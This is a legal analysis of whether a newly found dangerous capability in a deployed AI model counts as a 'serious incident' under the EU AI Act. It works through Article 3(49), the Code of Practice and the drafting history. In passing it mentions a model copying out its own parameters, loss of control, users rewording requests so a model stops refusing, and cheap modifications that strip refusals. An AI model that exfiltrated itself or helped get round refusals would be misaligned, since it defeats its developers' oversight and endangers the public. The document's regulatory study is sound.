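# Does a Harmless Capability Discovery Count as a Serious Incident under the EU AI Act?

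## What are the rules, and what is a newly found capability?

The EU AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its parts have taken effect in stages. One part covers companies that develop the most capable AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. These companies must report "serious incidents" to the European AI Office, a unit of the European Commission. Their obligations are less obvious when somebody finds that a model already on the market can do something dangerous, such as plan an intrusion into a power grid's control systems, but nobody has been harmed.

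On the ordinary reading of the Act, the company does not have to report such a finding as a serious incident. Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunctioning that "directly or indirectly leads to" one of a list of harms, and a finding that has led to none of them does not meet that definition. The AI Office may still learn of the finding, because most of the large developers have signed a code of practice under which they document their models' risks for the Office. The Commission can also ask about a capability whether or not anyone has reported it.

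### Models, systems and systemic risk

A general-purpose AI model is one that can perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that developers can build into many different products. The law treats the product separately, as an AI system. In its published FAQ on the Act, the European Commission relies on recital 97, which says that a model becomes a system only when someone adds further components, such as a user interface. ChatGPT, for example, is an AI system built on OpenAI's general-purpose GPT models.

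The distinction causes a difficulty because Article 3(49) covers incidents of an AI system, whereas the companies with the reporting duty are providers of models. The European Commission deals with this by applying the definition to models. It treats as a serious incident any incident or malfunctioning of a model that directly or indirectly leads to one of the events on the same list. Because the list is unchanged, this does not loosen the requirement that harm has resulted. The Commission also adds a category of its own, serious cybersecurity breaches of the model or its physical infrastructure. These include theft of the model's parameters (the numbers that training produces and that make up the model) and cases where the model copies them out itself. Both the extension to models and the added category are interpretations by the enforcing authority, and a court could disagree with either.

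Only providers of models "with systemic risk" have the duty. Article 3(65) ties systemic risk to the capabilities of the most advanced models and to actual or reasonably foreseeable large-scale effects. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives the main examples: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control over AI, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

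The usual test for membership of the class is computing power. The Act presumes that a model belongs if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic calculations). A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model passing that mark, or of learning that it will. The provider can try to rebut the presumption with evidence that the model is weaker than the most advanced ones. Evidence of safeguards will generally not be enough, because the Commission considers that safeguards make a model's systemic risk acceptable but do not remove it. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less computing power if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. It can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel of independent experts. A capability discovery could therefore bring a smaller model into the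 class even if no harm has occurred.

The European Commission regards every version a provider develops from the same large pre-training run (the long first stage of training) as the same model, even if the provider sells it under a new name. So if an update gives a model a dangerous new ability, that is legally a new fact about a model already on the market.

The AI Office has no legal personality separate from the Commission. Under Article 3(47) of the Act, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's annotated *Article 75*, references to the Office mean the Commission. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) cites an official who said the Office had 145 staff, including 38 in its AI safety team.

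### Why capabilities come to light after release

Training produces a model's abilities without the developer specifying each one, so the developer has to test the model to find out what it can do. A failed test shows only that these testers, using these methods, did not get the model to succeed. Specialists call drawing out a model's abilities "elicitation" and failing to draw them out fully "under-elicitation".

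People can get a model to do new things after release even if nobody alters it. A user may find a better prompt, for instance by adding worked examples, splitting the task into steps, or wording it so that the model no longer refuses. Someone may connect the model to a web browser or let it run code, so that a model that could previously only describe an attack can now attempt one. A model that nearly always fails a hard task may sometimes solve it if it has more computing power at run time to reason for longer or try many times. People outside a company also far outnumber its own testers, and some of them will know more about virology or industrial control systems than anyone the company employs.

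The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) describes how the Code allows for capabilities found after a model has been assessed. Signatories set their limits of acceptable risk with a safety margin that covers capabilities their tests failed to bring out and those that emerge later. They repeat lighter tests at trigger points, which they can tie to a change in run-time computing power or in the model's "affordances" (roughly, its tools and permissions). They give independent evaluators free access to their most advanced models, including variants with minimal safety constraints, and promise not to retaliate against people who test in good faith and publish their findings. Those people can normally publish within 30 business days, unless heightened systemic risk justifies a longer delay. A provider may well learn of a dangerous capability from an outsider and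 have about six weeks before it becomes public.

A capability discovery here means learning that a model already on the market has a dangerous capability that its provider had not established before. The finding is only about ability, so the model may have no tendency to do the dangerous thing unasked, and perhaps nobody has ever used it that way.

According to the European Commission, a model that a company uses only internally still counts as "on the market", at least if it is essential to a product or service that the company provides to others in the Union, or if its use affects the rights of people there. The Act does not cover models that a developer builds and uses solely for scientific research.

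### What binds whom, and since when

Article 55 imposes four duties on providers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave). They must assess and mitigate systemic risks at Union level. They must track, document and report relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures without undue delay. They must protect the model and its infrastructure against intrusion and theft. Only the reporting duty, in point (c) of the first paragraph, refers to serious incidents. A provider that learns of a dangerous capability must therefore assess and mitigate the risk even when it has no serious incident to report.

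The Act covers anyone who places a general-purpose model on the Union market, whether they are based in the Union or in a third country (Article 2, in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have two extra years to comply. Under the rule about pre-training runs, a "new" release in late 2026 may still fall within this transitional period if it descends from an old enough run.

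High-risk AI systems are those used for sensitive purposes, such as recruitment or law enforcement, and those in certain regulated products. The rules for these systems follow a separate timetable, which legislators postponed in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026).

| Date | What starts |
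|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Article 55 duties, for models placed on the market from this date |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to enforce those duties |
| 2 August 2027 | Article 55 duties for models placed on the market earlier |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk requirements for sensitive uses (Annex III) |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk requirements for AI in regulated products (Annex I) |

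The model duties carried no sanctions in their first year, but they do now. The law firm Wilson Sonsini's briefing *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3 percent of the provider's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #103* (2026), the Commission can also demand documents (Article 91), arrange independent evaluations with access to the model (Article 92), and require mitigation or, in extreme cases, withdrawal or recall (Article 93).

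The European Commission describes "technical compliance dialogues" with companies as its first choice, ahead of its formal powers, in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. The AI Office still sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after the powers took effect, according to the lawyer Andreas Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. He also reports that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55.

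The Commission does not have to wait for a serious incident before it uses these powers. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows its evaluators as much access to a model as the provider's own employees have. The Commission can also order urgent interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, where there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests. To do so, it must make a prima facie finding that the provider has infringed the Act, and a dangerous capability is not an infringement in itself. The harm requirement therefore limits what a provider must report without being asked, but the Commission can ask about much more. It is doubtful how much this helps, because the Commission has to know enough to ask the right question, and with a safety team of 38 it will often depend on the companies for that knowledge.

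### The Code of Practice and who has signed it

The Act states the Article 55 duties in a few lines. Most of the practical detail is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published on 10 July 2025. Only one of its three chapters, Safety and Security, concerns models with systemic risk, and its Commitment 9 covers serious incidents.

The Code is voluntary. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that it is an adequate way for providers to demonstrate compliance. A provider may use another method but must explain to the Commission why it is adequate.

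In recital 41 of the Digital Omnibus, the legislators say that such codes have limited legal effect and, in particular, grant no "presumption of conformity", which would mean regulators assumed that a company following the Code complied with the Act. This contradicts CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, which wrote when the Code appeared that it did offer this presumption. A signatory that keeps all its commitments is in a strong position, but the Commission could still find that it had breached Article 55.

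A voluntary code also cannot change a definition in the Act. If signatories have promised to report things to the AI Office that Article 3(49) does not cover, that promise does not bind a company that has not signed, although the Commission may well expect something comparable from it.

In September 2026, the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the Safety and Security Chapter, which is the relevant chapter here. Meta declined to sign, arguing that the Code restricts innovation and that Europe was on the wrong path on AI (Euronews, 2025). DeepSeek and Alibaba, which make widely used Chinese models, are not on the list either.

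### Article 55, Article 73 and the Digital Omnibus

Article 73 of the Act also requires providers to report serious incidents, and it is easy to confuse with Article 55 because both use the definition in Article 3(49). Under Article 73, providers of high-risk AI systems report to the national market surveillance authorities. Under Article 55, providers of models with systemic risk report to the AI Office and, as appropriate, to national authorities. If a recruitment tool built on another company's model unlawfully screened out older applicants, the tool's maker might have to report under Article 73. The model's provider might have to report under Article 55 if a malfunction in the model led to the discrimination. Article 73 also sets deadlines in days, whereas Article 55 requires only that providers report "without undue delay".

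The Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, did not change the core of either duty. Its only amendments to Article 3 narrow the term "safety component" and add two definitions of company size. Point 49 is unchanged, as are Articles 51 (the systemic-risk class), 55, 73 and 101 (fines on model providers). During negotiations on the bill, Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* predicted that the delay for high-risk systems would not directly affect the powers over general-purpose models, and the adopted text confirms this.

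Two of the amendments are indirectly relevant. A new Article 75(1a) redirects some Article 73 reports to the AI Office, mainly those about high-risk systems whose provider also developed the underlying model. Such a provider could have to send the AI Office two reports on the same event, under different articles. The legislators also replaced Article 56(6), removing the Commission's power to approve a code of practice by implementing act. In explaining this change, they say that codes do not provide a presumption of conformity.

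Article 73 has not been postponed, but the rules that classify a system as high-risk have been, so Article 73 has little to apply to until December 2027. Until then, the relevant incident duty is the one in Article 55.

Little can be inferred from the legislators' silence on Article 3(49). They did use the Omnibus to respond to recent events, by banning AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without consent. But the Omnibus was a simplification measure that the Commission proposed in November 2025, well before the model incidents of summer 2026. Nothing in its recitals suggests that anyone considered whether the definition of a serious incident should cover dangers that have not yet caused harm.

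## What does Article 3(49) require, element by element?

Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an "incident or malfunctioning of an AI ..." that directly or indirectly leads to at least one of four outcomes. Either an incident or a malfunctioning satisfies the first element, but an event that leads to none of the four outcomes is not a serious incident, however alarming it is.

| Point | Outcome | Qualifier in the text |
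|---|---|---|
| (a) | Death of a person, or serious harm to a person's health | "Serious", for harm to health |
| (b) | Disruption of the management or operation of critical infrastructure | "Serious and irreversible" |
| (c) | Infringement of obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights | None |
| (d) | Harm to property or the environment | "Serious" |

One of the listed outcomes is enough. According to *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* (2024), the word "any" before the list implies that the outcomes have no ranking and need not occur together.

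The law firm DLA Piper (2025) observes that the Act leaves many of these terms undefined or vague, and that industry has criticised the resulting confusion. The fullest official explanation is in the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act*, released for consultation in September 2025. That guidance is for providers of high-risk systems and expressly excludes the Article 55 duty, so it can guide model providers only by analogy. The analogy is fair for the outcomes the definition lists, since both duties use the same definition and it would be odd if "serious harm to property" meant different things for the maker of a recruitment tool and for OpenAI. It is weaker where the Commission's explanation depends on something only high-risk systems have, such as a specific intended purpose.

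The guidance is also unfinished. Article 73(7), as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 73*, required the Commission to issue it by 2 August 2025, but even the draft came after that date. The law firm Latham & Watkins (2025) expected a final version to apply from 2 August 2026. At the end of May 2026, the consultation page (European Commission, *AI Act*, 2025) still had only the draft, and the Commission does not appear to have adopted a final version since. The draft has bracketed dots in several places where further examples should go. Finishing the guidance is probably much less urgent now that the high-risk rules have been postponed to December 2027.

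### An "incident or malfunctioning"

The Act does not define "incident" on its own. The European Commission, drawing on how other Union laws use the word, describes an incident as an unplanned deviation in a system's performance. Its examples of incidents and malfunctions include misclassifications, significant drops in accuracy, temporary downtime and unexpected behaviour.

A capability discovery does not fit this description well. When researchers find that a model can plan an intrusion into a power grid, they learn about an ability the model already had. An ability that nobody has used is hard to call a deviation in performance.

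However, people usually discover a capability by running the model, so most discoveries include at least one test run in which the model did the dangerous thing, or did it against a mock target. That run is an event, and if the provider had expected the model to fail, it can reasonably be described as "unexpected system behaviour". A discovery by inference may involve no event at all, for instance when a provider concludes from a related model's results that its own model must have the same capability.

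The Commission's comparison with other laws suggests a stricter reading of "incident". The NIS2 Directive, the Union's cybersecurity law for essential and important services, defines an incident as an event that compromises data or services. The Commission infers that "event" tends to mean the bare occurrence and "incident" its concrete result. Under that reading, a model that breaks into a mock control system in a sealed test environment has produced an event but not an incident, because it has compromised nothing real. But the Commission also says that these sectoral definitions do not apply to the AI Act, so a provider could not safely rely on the NIS2 definition.

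Article 3(49) of the AI Act has no equivalent to the Medical Device Regulation's rule that an incident includes any inadequacy in the information the manufacturer supplies. Under such a rule, a company whose documentation had missed a dangerous ability would arguably have an incident as soon as the omission was discovered.

"Malfunctioning" is hard to apply to a model that writes working attack code on request, because the model has done what the user asked. Under the European Commission's two tests, a system malfunctions if one of its functions does not perform as intended, or if the system fails to uphold the performance that its provider stated in the technical documentation. The second test covers both the intended purpose and reasonably foreseeable misuse.

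Whether a model has malfunctioned presumably depends on what its provider intended, and providers commonly train their models to refuse dangerous requests. If a user gets round the refusal by rewording the request, the safeguard has not worked as intended. That failure could be a malfunction, even though the model's ability to write the code is not.

The documentation test works similarly. Model providers must keep technical documentation that includes their evaluation results. If this documentation records that a model refuses 99 percent of requests for help with a certain kind of attack, and an outside tester finds a wording that succeeds nearly every time, the model has failed to uphold its stated performance. But if the documentation records only that the model could not carry out the attack, and it turns out that it can, the model has done better than its provider said, and "fails to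 uphold" is a strange way to describe that.

Whether a hidden ability counts as a malfunction therefore depends partly on the conditions in which it was found. An evaluator who receives a version without the usual refusals, as the Code of Practice allows, may well find such an ability. That is not a malfunction, because the provider removed the safeguards on purpose. A member of the public who finds the same ability in the ordinary product has a better case for calling it a malfunction.

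The Commission advises against drawing a strict line between "incident" and "malfunction", so a finding that is not a malfunction may still count as an incident. Because this element is loose, many capability discoveries will at least arguably meet it, and a provider would be unwise to rely on it to argue that a discovery is not a serious incident.

### "Of an AI system"

In the Article 73 draft, the European Commission acknowledges that Article 3(49)'s definition of a serious incident covers only AI systems. The Act does not define a serious incident for AI models.

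The most literal solution keeps the definition as written and has a model provider report serious incidents in the systems that run on its model. The duty would still cover many incidents, because a model can hurt people only when somebody runs it in a system. Recital 97 partly supports this solution. As quoted in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), it provides that the rules for models also apply when a model forms part of a system. For example, OpenAI could not avoid its duties as a model provider by pointing out that the harm occurred in ChatGPT, which is a system.

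The Commission prefers to read the definition as if it covered models directly. This matters when a model does damage without being part of a recognisable product, for instance during a developer's own tests. The Commission also treats all of a provider's versions from one pre-training run as the same model, so something an unreleased version does in a laboratory could count as an incident involving a model already on sale.

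The definition of an AI system may still cover some of these cases. Article 3(1) defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs such as content or decisions. A model that testers have connected to a browser and a code interpreter seems to fit, even if nobody sells that combination. Unlike Article 73, Article 3(49) is not limited to systems on the Union market.

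A model on its own is not an AI system, but a tester nearly always adds something to it, even if it is only a short program that sends prompts and displays the answers. Neither the Act nor the Commission's guidelines settle whether such a program is enough to make the model an AI system.

A provider facing a fine could object that the European Commission has no power to broaden a definition through guidelines. The Commission will base its enforcement on its guidelines, but it accepts that they do not bind providers and that only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The objection has some force, particularly because the legislators amended Article 3 in 2026 and did not change point 49. But they also gave model providers the reporting duty and presumably meant it to work. The objection hardly matters for a capability discovery, since replacing "system" with "model" does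 not change the four outcomes.

It can also be unclear who counts as a model's provider after another company has modified it. Somebody may find, for example, that a little extra training on virology papers gives a model a dangerous ability that it lacked on release. According to the European Commission, the company that modifies a model becomes the provider of the modified version only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rule of thumb, this means using more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the original took 6 × 10^25 operations, the threshold would be 2 × 10^25, far more than most modifications need. The original developer will usually remain the only provider with Article 55 duties, even when the dangerous ability appears only after someone else's work.

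The Commission justifies its threshold partly by arguing that an original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such large modifications will change the systemic risk. This implies that providers can be expected to foresee the effects of smaller ones, which seems optimistic given how few resources some modifications need to remove a model's refusals.

### "Directly or indirectly leads to"

Someone might use the word "indirectly" to argue that Article 3(49) covers capability discoveries, on the grounds that a dangerous ability makes harm more likely and so indirectly leads to it.

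The European Commission's draft uses the word differently. It treats an incident as causal if the harm "in its concrete form" would not, or would probably not, have occurred without it. Applying this test means asking whether an actual harm would have happened anyway, so it cannot be applied where there is no harm.

The Commission's examples of indirect causation also end with someone worse off. An AI system misreads a medical image, a physician relies on it and makes the wrong diagnosis, and the patient suffers harm. A credit-scoring system wrongly marks somebody as unreliable, and a lender refuses the loan. A recruitment system discards good candidates because of their gender or ethnicity, and the employer considers only the rest. The causation is indirect in each case because a human decision comes between the system and the result.

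With a general-purpose model, the chain could be much longer. A model might write code that a criminal adapts and sells to another criminal, who uses it to disable a hospital's computers. A patient might then die because treatment comes too late. The death could still be an indirect result of an incident involving the model. If the hospital discovers the code before anyone runs it, the chain starts the same way but ends without any of the listed outcomes.

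Article 73(2) requires providers of high-risk systems to report once they have established a causal link between the system and a serious incident, or "the reasonable likelihood of such a link". This refers to the likelihood that the system caused an incident that has already happened. A provider that thinks its system was probably responsible for a patient's death must therefore report before it is certain. The phrase does not create a duty to report when no patient has died, even if the provider is certain that its system could kill one. It also does not appear in Article 55.

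Article 3(49) refers to "an" incident that "leads to" harm, which suggests a particular occurrence with a particular result. Article 73(1) supports this reading, as it requires a report to the authorities of the member state where "that incident occurred". The present tense of "leads to" leaves a little room for argument, because the definition could be read as covering incidents of a type that tends to cause harm. People say that smoking leads to cancer, for example, without meaning that a particular smoker has fallen ill.

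Elsewhere in Article 3, the legislators explicitly included likely harm when they wanted to cover it. Point 61 defines a "widespread infringement", broadly a breach of Union law affecting people in several member states, as an act or omission that "has harmed or is likely to harm" their collective interests. Article 73(3) sets a two-day deadline for reporting such infringements, but the European Commission requires the infringement to qualify as a serious incident as well, so likely harm alone is not enough.

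The comparison with cybersecurity law does not support a wider reading either. Under the NIS2 Directive, companies must report an incident that "has caused or is capable of causing" severe operational disruption. When the Commission explains which of these incidents also count as serious incidents under the AI Act, it mentions only those that have caused the disruption, and it adds that the disruption must be irreversible. The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act covered incidents that "might lead" to harm, but those words are not in the final text.

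The Commission's reporting form for model providers, published in November 2025, shows that the Commission had harmful events in mind. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the form asks for the incident's start and end dates, the chain of events, the resulting harm and the victim or affected group. A provider with only a capability discovery to report could not sensibly complete the last two items. However, a form cannot change the law, and providers may record that some information is missing.

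The draft sets one more limit on causation. The European Commission would count harm only if people were using the system for its intended purpose or misusing it in a reasonably foreseeable way. Using a chatbot to attack a power grid is misuse, but whether it was foreseeable may depend on what the provider knew about the model's abilities. A company that had read a researcher's report on its model's skill at planning grid intrusions could hardly argue that such an attack was unforeseeable. The discovery would not itself be a serious incident, but it would help show that a later attack was one.

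### Harm to people, infrastructure, property and the environment

For harm to health, the European Commission draws heavily on medical device guidance. Serious harm to one person is enough, and it can include a life-threatening illness, even temporary impairment of a bodily function, a hospital stay, a chronic disease, or a psychological illness that keeps the person from significant life activities.

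The list also includes medical or surgical intervention to prevent a life-threatening illness or an impairment. If someone used a model's instructions to make a toxin, and a person exposed to it stayed well only because doctors treated them in time, the treatment could count as serious harm. This is the closest the Commission comes to counting averted harm, but it still requires a patient, and a laboratory finding that the model's instructions would work doesn't involve one.

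Critical infrastructure has the highest threshold of the four, because the disruption must be both serious and irreversible. The Act takes its definition of critical infrastructure from the Critical Entities Resilience Directive, which covers assets, facilities, equipment, networks and systems necessary to provide an essential service. The Commission would treat a disruption as serious if, for example, it might result in an imminent threat to life or if it destroyed key infrastructure. The word "might" applies only to the threat to life. The disruption itself must have happened, so harm is still required.

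Irreversibility is harder to show. The European Commission's examples include damage that requires rebuilding physical infrastructure, the loss of essential records that nobody can reliably reconstruct, and the permanent disablement of a power substation that would take years to replace. An attack that blacked out a city for a day would not normally qualify under this heading if engineers restored the supply without lasting damage. It might still qualify under another heading if, say, someone died because a ventilator lost power. The Commission wants providers of high-risk systems to file an initial report within the two-day deadline even if they do not yet know whether a disruption is irreversible. This applies only to disruptions that have occurred, so the possibility of a future one does not trigger a report.

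Under the draft, the main test for property is whether the damage makes it unusable for its intended purpose. Repair cost and loss of value are not decisive, but the Commission adds that they should "in any case exceed 5% of the purchase price". Other factors include cultural significance, effects on people's livelihoods, whether restoration is possible, and knock-on damage to related operations. The financial measures suit machines better than software. The draft does not explain whether corrupted data or a compromised server counts as damaged property, which is unfortunate because the damage a general-purpose model does is quite likely to be digital.

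Even real-world disturbance can fall short of the outcomes listed in Article 3(49). OpenAI filed a serious incident report about its agents' activity on a dormant German wiki, but *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) goes through the listed outcomes and concludes that the episode did not obviously meet any of them.

For environmental harm, the Commission draws on two existing directives. The Environmental Liability Directive covers damage to protected species and habitats, water and land. The Commission takes four considerations from the Environmental Crime Directive: the original condition of the environment, how long the damage lasts, how far it extends and whether it is reversible. That directive uses them to judge "likely" as well as actual damage, but the AI guidance uses them only to decide whether harm is serious. They do not remove Article 3(49)'s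 requirement that harm has resulted.

### Infringement of fundamental-rights obligations

Unlike the other three points, point (c) does not contain the word "serious", and it covers infringements of legal obligations, which need not injure anybody. If a harmless finding could meet the definition at all, it would be under point (c).

The European Commission acknowledges the missing word and reads it into the provision. It wants providers to report only infringements that "significantly interfere with Charter-protected rights on a large scale" (the Charter is the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights). Its examples are a recruitment system that excludes candidates by ethnicity or gender, a credit-scoring system that excludes people from certain neighbourhoods, and a biometric system that frequently misidentifies people of different ethnic backgrounds.

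The Commission's first reason is that the reporting duty applies only to serious incidents, so point (c) must be about serious infringements. This is close to circular, because Article 3(49) itself determines which incidents are serious, and under point (c) an infringement is sufficient. The second reason, that focusing on serious incidents filters out reports that require no action, is better. A great deal of Union law protects fundamental rights, including much of data protection and equality law, and authorities would struggle if they received a report every time a chatbot disclosed one person's address.

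Even so, the text counts against the Commission's reading. The legislators put "serious" into each of the other three points and left it out of this one. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation whose incident definitions the Commission tries to follow where possible, defines a serious AI incident in very similar terms, but refers to a "serious" violation of human rights or a "serious" breach of obligations. The Commission's reading in effect adds the OECD's "serious" to this point.

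The requirement of large scale is the least convincing part. Under point (a), the death of one person is enough. If the aim is to make point (c) consistent with the points around it, a grave infringement of one person's rights should be enough too. Article 73(9) and (10), in the text reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, limit reporting to point (c) for certain medical devices and for some systems in sectors with their own equivalent reporting rules, so a narrower reading of point (c) also reduces what those providers must report under the AI Act. A court might accept some minimum level of seriousness, but the Commission would have difficulty showing a basis for its numbers.

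Even under a lower threshold, not every worrying ability would be an infringement, because most obligations that protect fundamental rights concern what people and organisations do. For example, an employer must not discriminate between applicants. If a model could sort applicants by ethnicity but has never done so, that ability alone does not put any employer in breach.

The Digital Omnibus added a rule that gives more weight to capabilities. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the new ban on sexual deepfakes and child sexual abuse material covers systems designed to produce such material. It also bars companies from placing a system on the market if the system lacks adequate safeguards and its "capabilities", design or training make such output reasonably foreseeable and reproducible without significant technical modification. The ban starts in December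 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page.

Suppose a tester finds that an image generator launched after that date will undress identifiable people in photographs. The tester used only photographs of colleagues who had agreed to take part, and nobody was harmed. The finding could still be evidence that the provider broke the law when it launched the product, and the ban is plausibly an obligation "intended to protect fundamental rights".

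Even this does not clearly amount to a serious incident, because Article 3(49) requires an incident or malfunctioning that leads to an infringement. In the example, the infringement was launching a system with that ability and without adequate safeguards. It was complete before the test began, so the test revealed it but did not cause it. The provider's best counter-argument to a report would therefore be that the infringement came before the test, whatever a court thought about seriousness.

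The case would be stronger if the safeguards had worked at launch and an update had then broken them, because the malfunction would come before the breach. But "placing on the market" means making something available for the first time, so a safeguard that fails later may not make the original launch unlawful. The authorities would have to treat the updated product as a new system or find another obligation that the failure infringed.

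## Can drafting history or purpose bring in harm that has not happened?

The wording of Article 3(49) leaves hardly any room for an incident that has caused no harm. But the Court of Justice held in *Merck* (1983) that courts must also consider a provision's context and the aims of the rules it belongs to. It has since accepted that a provision's origins can help to explain it. Anyone who wants providers to report capability discoveries as serious incidents can therefore look for support in the reporting duty, the definition's drafting history and the purpose of the rules.

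### What providers must track, document and report

Article 55(1)(c) requires providers to "keep track of, document, and report" relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures. Reporting means sending information to an authority. Documenting means making a record, whether or not anyone outside the company sees it. Keeping track is continuous, and it is the most promising of the three for a wide reading.

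A provider cannot keep track of serious incidents unless it watches for them, and much of what it notices will turn out to be harmless. Suppose a user complains that a model explained how to disable a safety valve at a chemical plant. The provider has to investigate to find out whether anybody followed the instructions. The duty to keep track therefore seems to involve some monitoring before the provider knows that a serious incident has happened. A provider that suspects harm but cannot confirm it also has little to lose by filing early because, as act legal notes, the Commission has made clear that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

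Article 55(1)(c) covers "relevant" information about serious incidents, which can also include a capability discovery made before the incident. Imagine that a researcher emails a company in March to warn that its model can plan an intrusion into a power grid's control systems. In June somebody uses the model to do this and permanently disables a substation. The March email is now relevant information about a serious incident, because it bears on what the company could have foreseen and which corrective measures it had available. The company should include the email in its report, which it cannot do if it deleted it in April. Evidence about the lead-up to an incident is easy to lose, so a careful provider will record capability discoveries as they come in, and there is a decent argument that Article 55(1)(c) obliges it to do so.

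The argument does not extend to reporting the email in March. All three verbs have the same object, information about serious incidents, and in March there was no serious incident for the email to be about. Point (c) does not cover information about possible serious incidents, because the legislators applied the word "possible" only to the corrective measures. They did include possible dangers in the duty to manage risk in point (b), which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55* reproduces next to point (c). Point (b) requires providers to assess and mitigate "possible" systemic risks that "may stem" from a model.

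### The words that the Council removed

The definition once covered potential harm. In the Commission's proposal of 21 April 2021, Article 3(44) covered any incident that "directly or indirectly leads, might have led or might lead" to a listed outcome. The European Parliament's amendments, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's official law database, show this wording beside Parliament's own. Under "might have led", a near miss could have been a serious incident, and "might lead" would have covered an incident whose consequences were still to come.

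The Council, where the governments of the member states negotiate, then rewrote the definition. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), a partial compromise text from that November, adds the words "or malfunctioning of an AI system" and a new outcome, the breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights. Both ideas were already in the Commission's draft of what is now Article 73, which required providers to report serious incidents and, separately, malfunctions that breached such obligations. The Council moved the second group into the definition.

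This probably explains why the fundamental-rights point lacks the word "serious". Such breaches were originally reportable in their own right, and the Commission's draft did not require them to be serious. This drafting history is another reason to doubt the Commission's recent view that only large-scale infringements count.

During the same process, the Council dropped the words about potential harm from its general approach, the negotiating position it adopted on 6 December 2022. Parliament's Amendment 199 of 14 June 2023 accepted the reference to malfunctioning and lengthened the list of outcomes, but kept both "might have led" and "might lead".

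The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a working document of 24 November, sets the three positions beside a draft agreement. The draft agreement follows the Council's position on the definition of "serious incident". That row is marked green, meaning the negotiators had settled the text and the governments only had to confirm it. In the published Act, as the Future of Life Institute reproduces it, the definition still has only "leads to".

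| Text | Date | Link between incident and harm |
|---|---|---|
| Commission proposal, Article 3(44) | 21 April 2021 | "leads, might have led or might lead" |
| Council general approach | 6 December 2022 | "leads" |
| Parliament's Amendment 199 | 14 June 2023 | "leads, might have led or might lead" |
| Draft agreement | 24 November 2023 | "leads" |
| Published Act, Article 3(49) | 2024 | "leads" |

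The drafting history is strong evidence against a wide reading. The negotiators had wording that covered potential harm, and Parliament had voted to keep it, but the final text omits it. A court that read "leads to" as including "might lead to" would be restoring the omitted wording.

The Court of Justice has used drafting history in a similar way. In *Inuit Tapiriit Kanatami* (2013), a challenge to the Union's ban on seal products, it decided that a new Treaty provision did not make it easier for individuals to challenge legislation, partly because the preparatory documents showed that the drafters had not intended this.

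Parliament's Amendment 204 introduced the definition of a "widespread infringement", which still covers likely harm in the published Act. The negotiators removed potential harm from another definition in Article 3 but kept it in this one, so they did not have a general policy of deleting it.

The first weakness in the historical argument is that nobody seems to have recorded a reason for the deletion. The Presidency (the member state chairing the Council) did not explain it in its covering notes to either document, and the definition was not among the twelve topics that it expected to need a political decision in December 2023. Some governments may have worried that authorities would receive too many reports, since nearly any software fault might lead to harm somewhere. Or they may have thought they were only tidying up the wording. That is hard to accept, because "might lead" plainly adds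 something to "leads", but the deletion is still weaker evidence than it would be if someone had explained it.

The timing matters more, because the negotiators agreed on this definition before they agreed that model providers would have to report any serious incidents. The legislators wrote it for high-risk systems, such as recruitment tools. In the November 2021 text, the Presidency proposed to clarify that offering a general-purpose system would not by itself trigger any of the Act's requirements. Two years later, the negotiators had already agreed on the definition, but the rules for "foundation models" (their earlier term for general-purpose models) were still on the list of open political questions. It would therefore be wrong to claim that they considered dangerous capabilities in models and decided against requiring reports about them.

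But the drafters then chose to use the existing term in Article 55, without giving it a special meaning for models. Someone also revised the definition between the November draft and the published Act, changing "damage" to "harm" and "breach" to "infringement", but did not restore "might lead".

A provider's opponents might also object to using internal Council papers. In *Antonissen* (1991), the Court refused to interpret legislation in light of a declaration in the Council's minutes that the text did not reflect. The objection has little force here because the internal papers show only who removed the words and roughly when. The removal itself is clear from comparing the Commission's published proposal with the published Act.

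The deleted words would not have settled whether a harmless discovery counts as a serious incident. The 2021 draft still required an incident, and a capability that a provider only infers from other test results may not involve one. The old wording would have made the most difference where a model did something dangerous but luck or a quick response prevented the harm.

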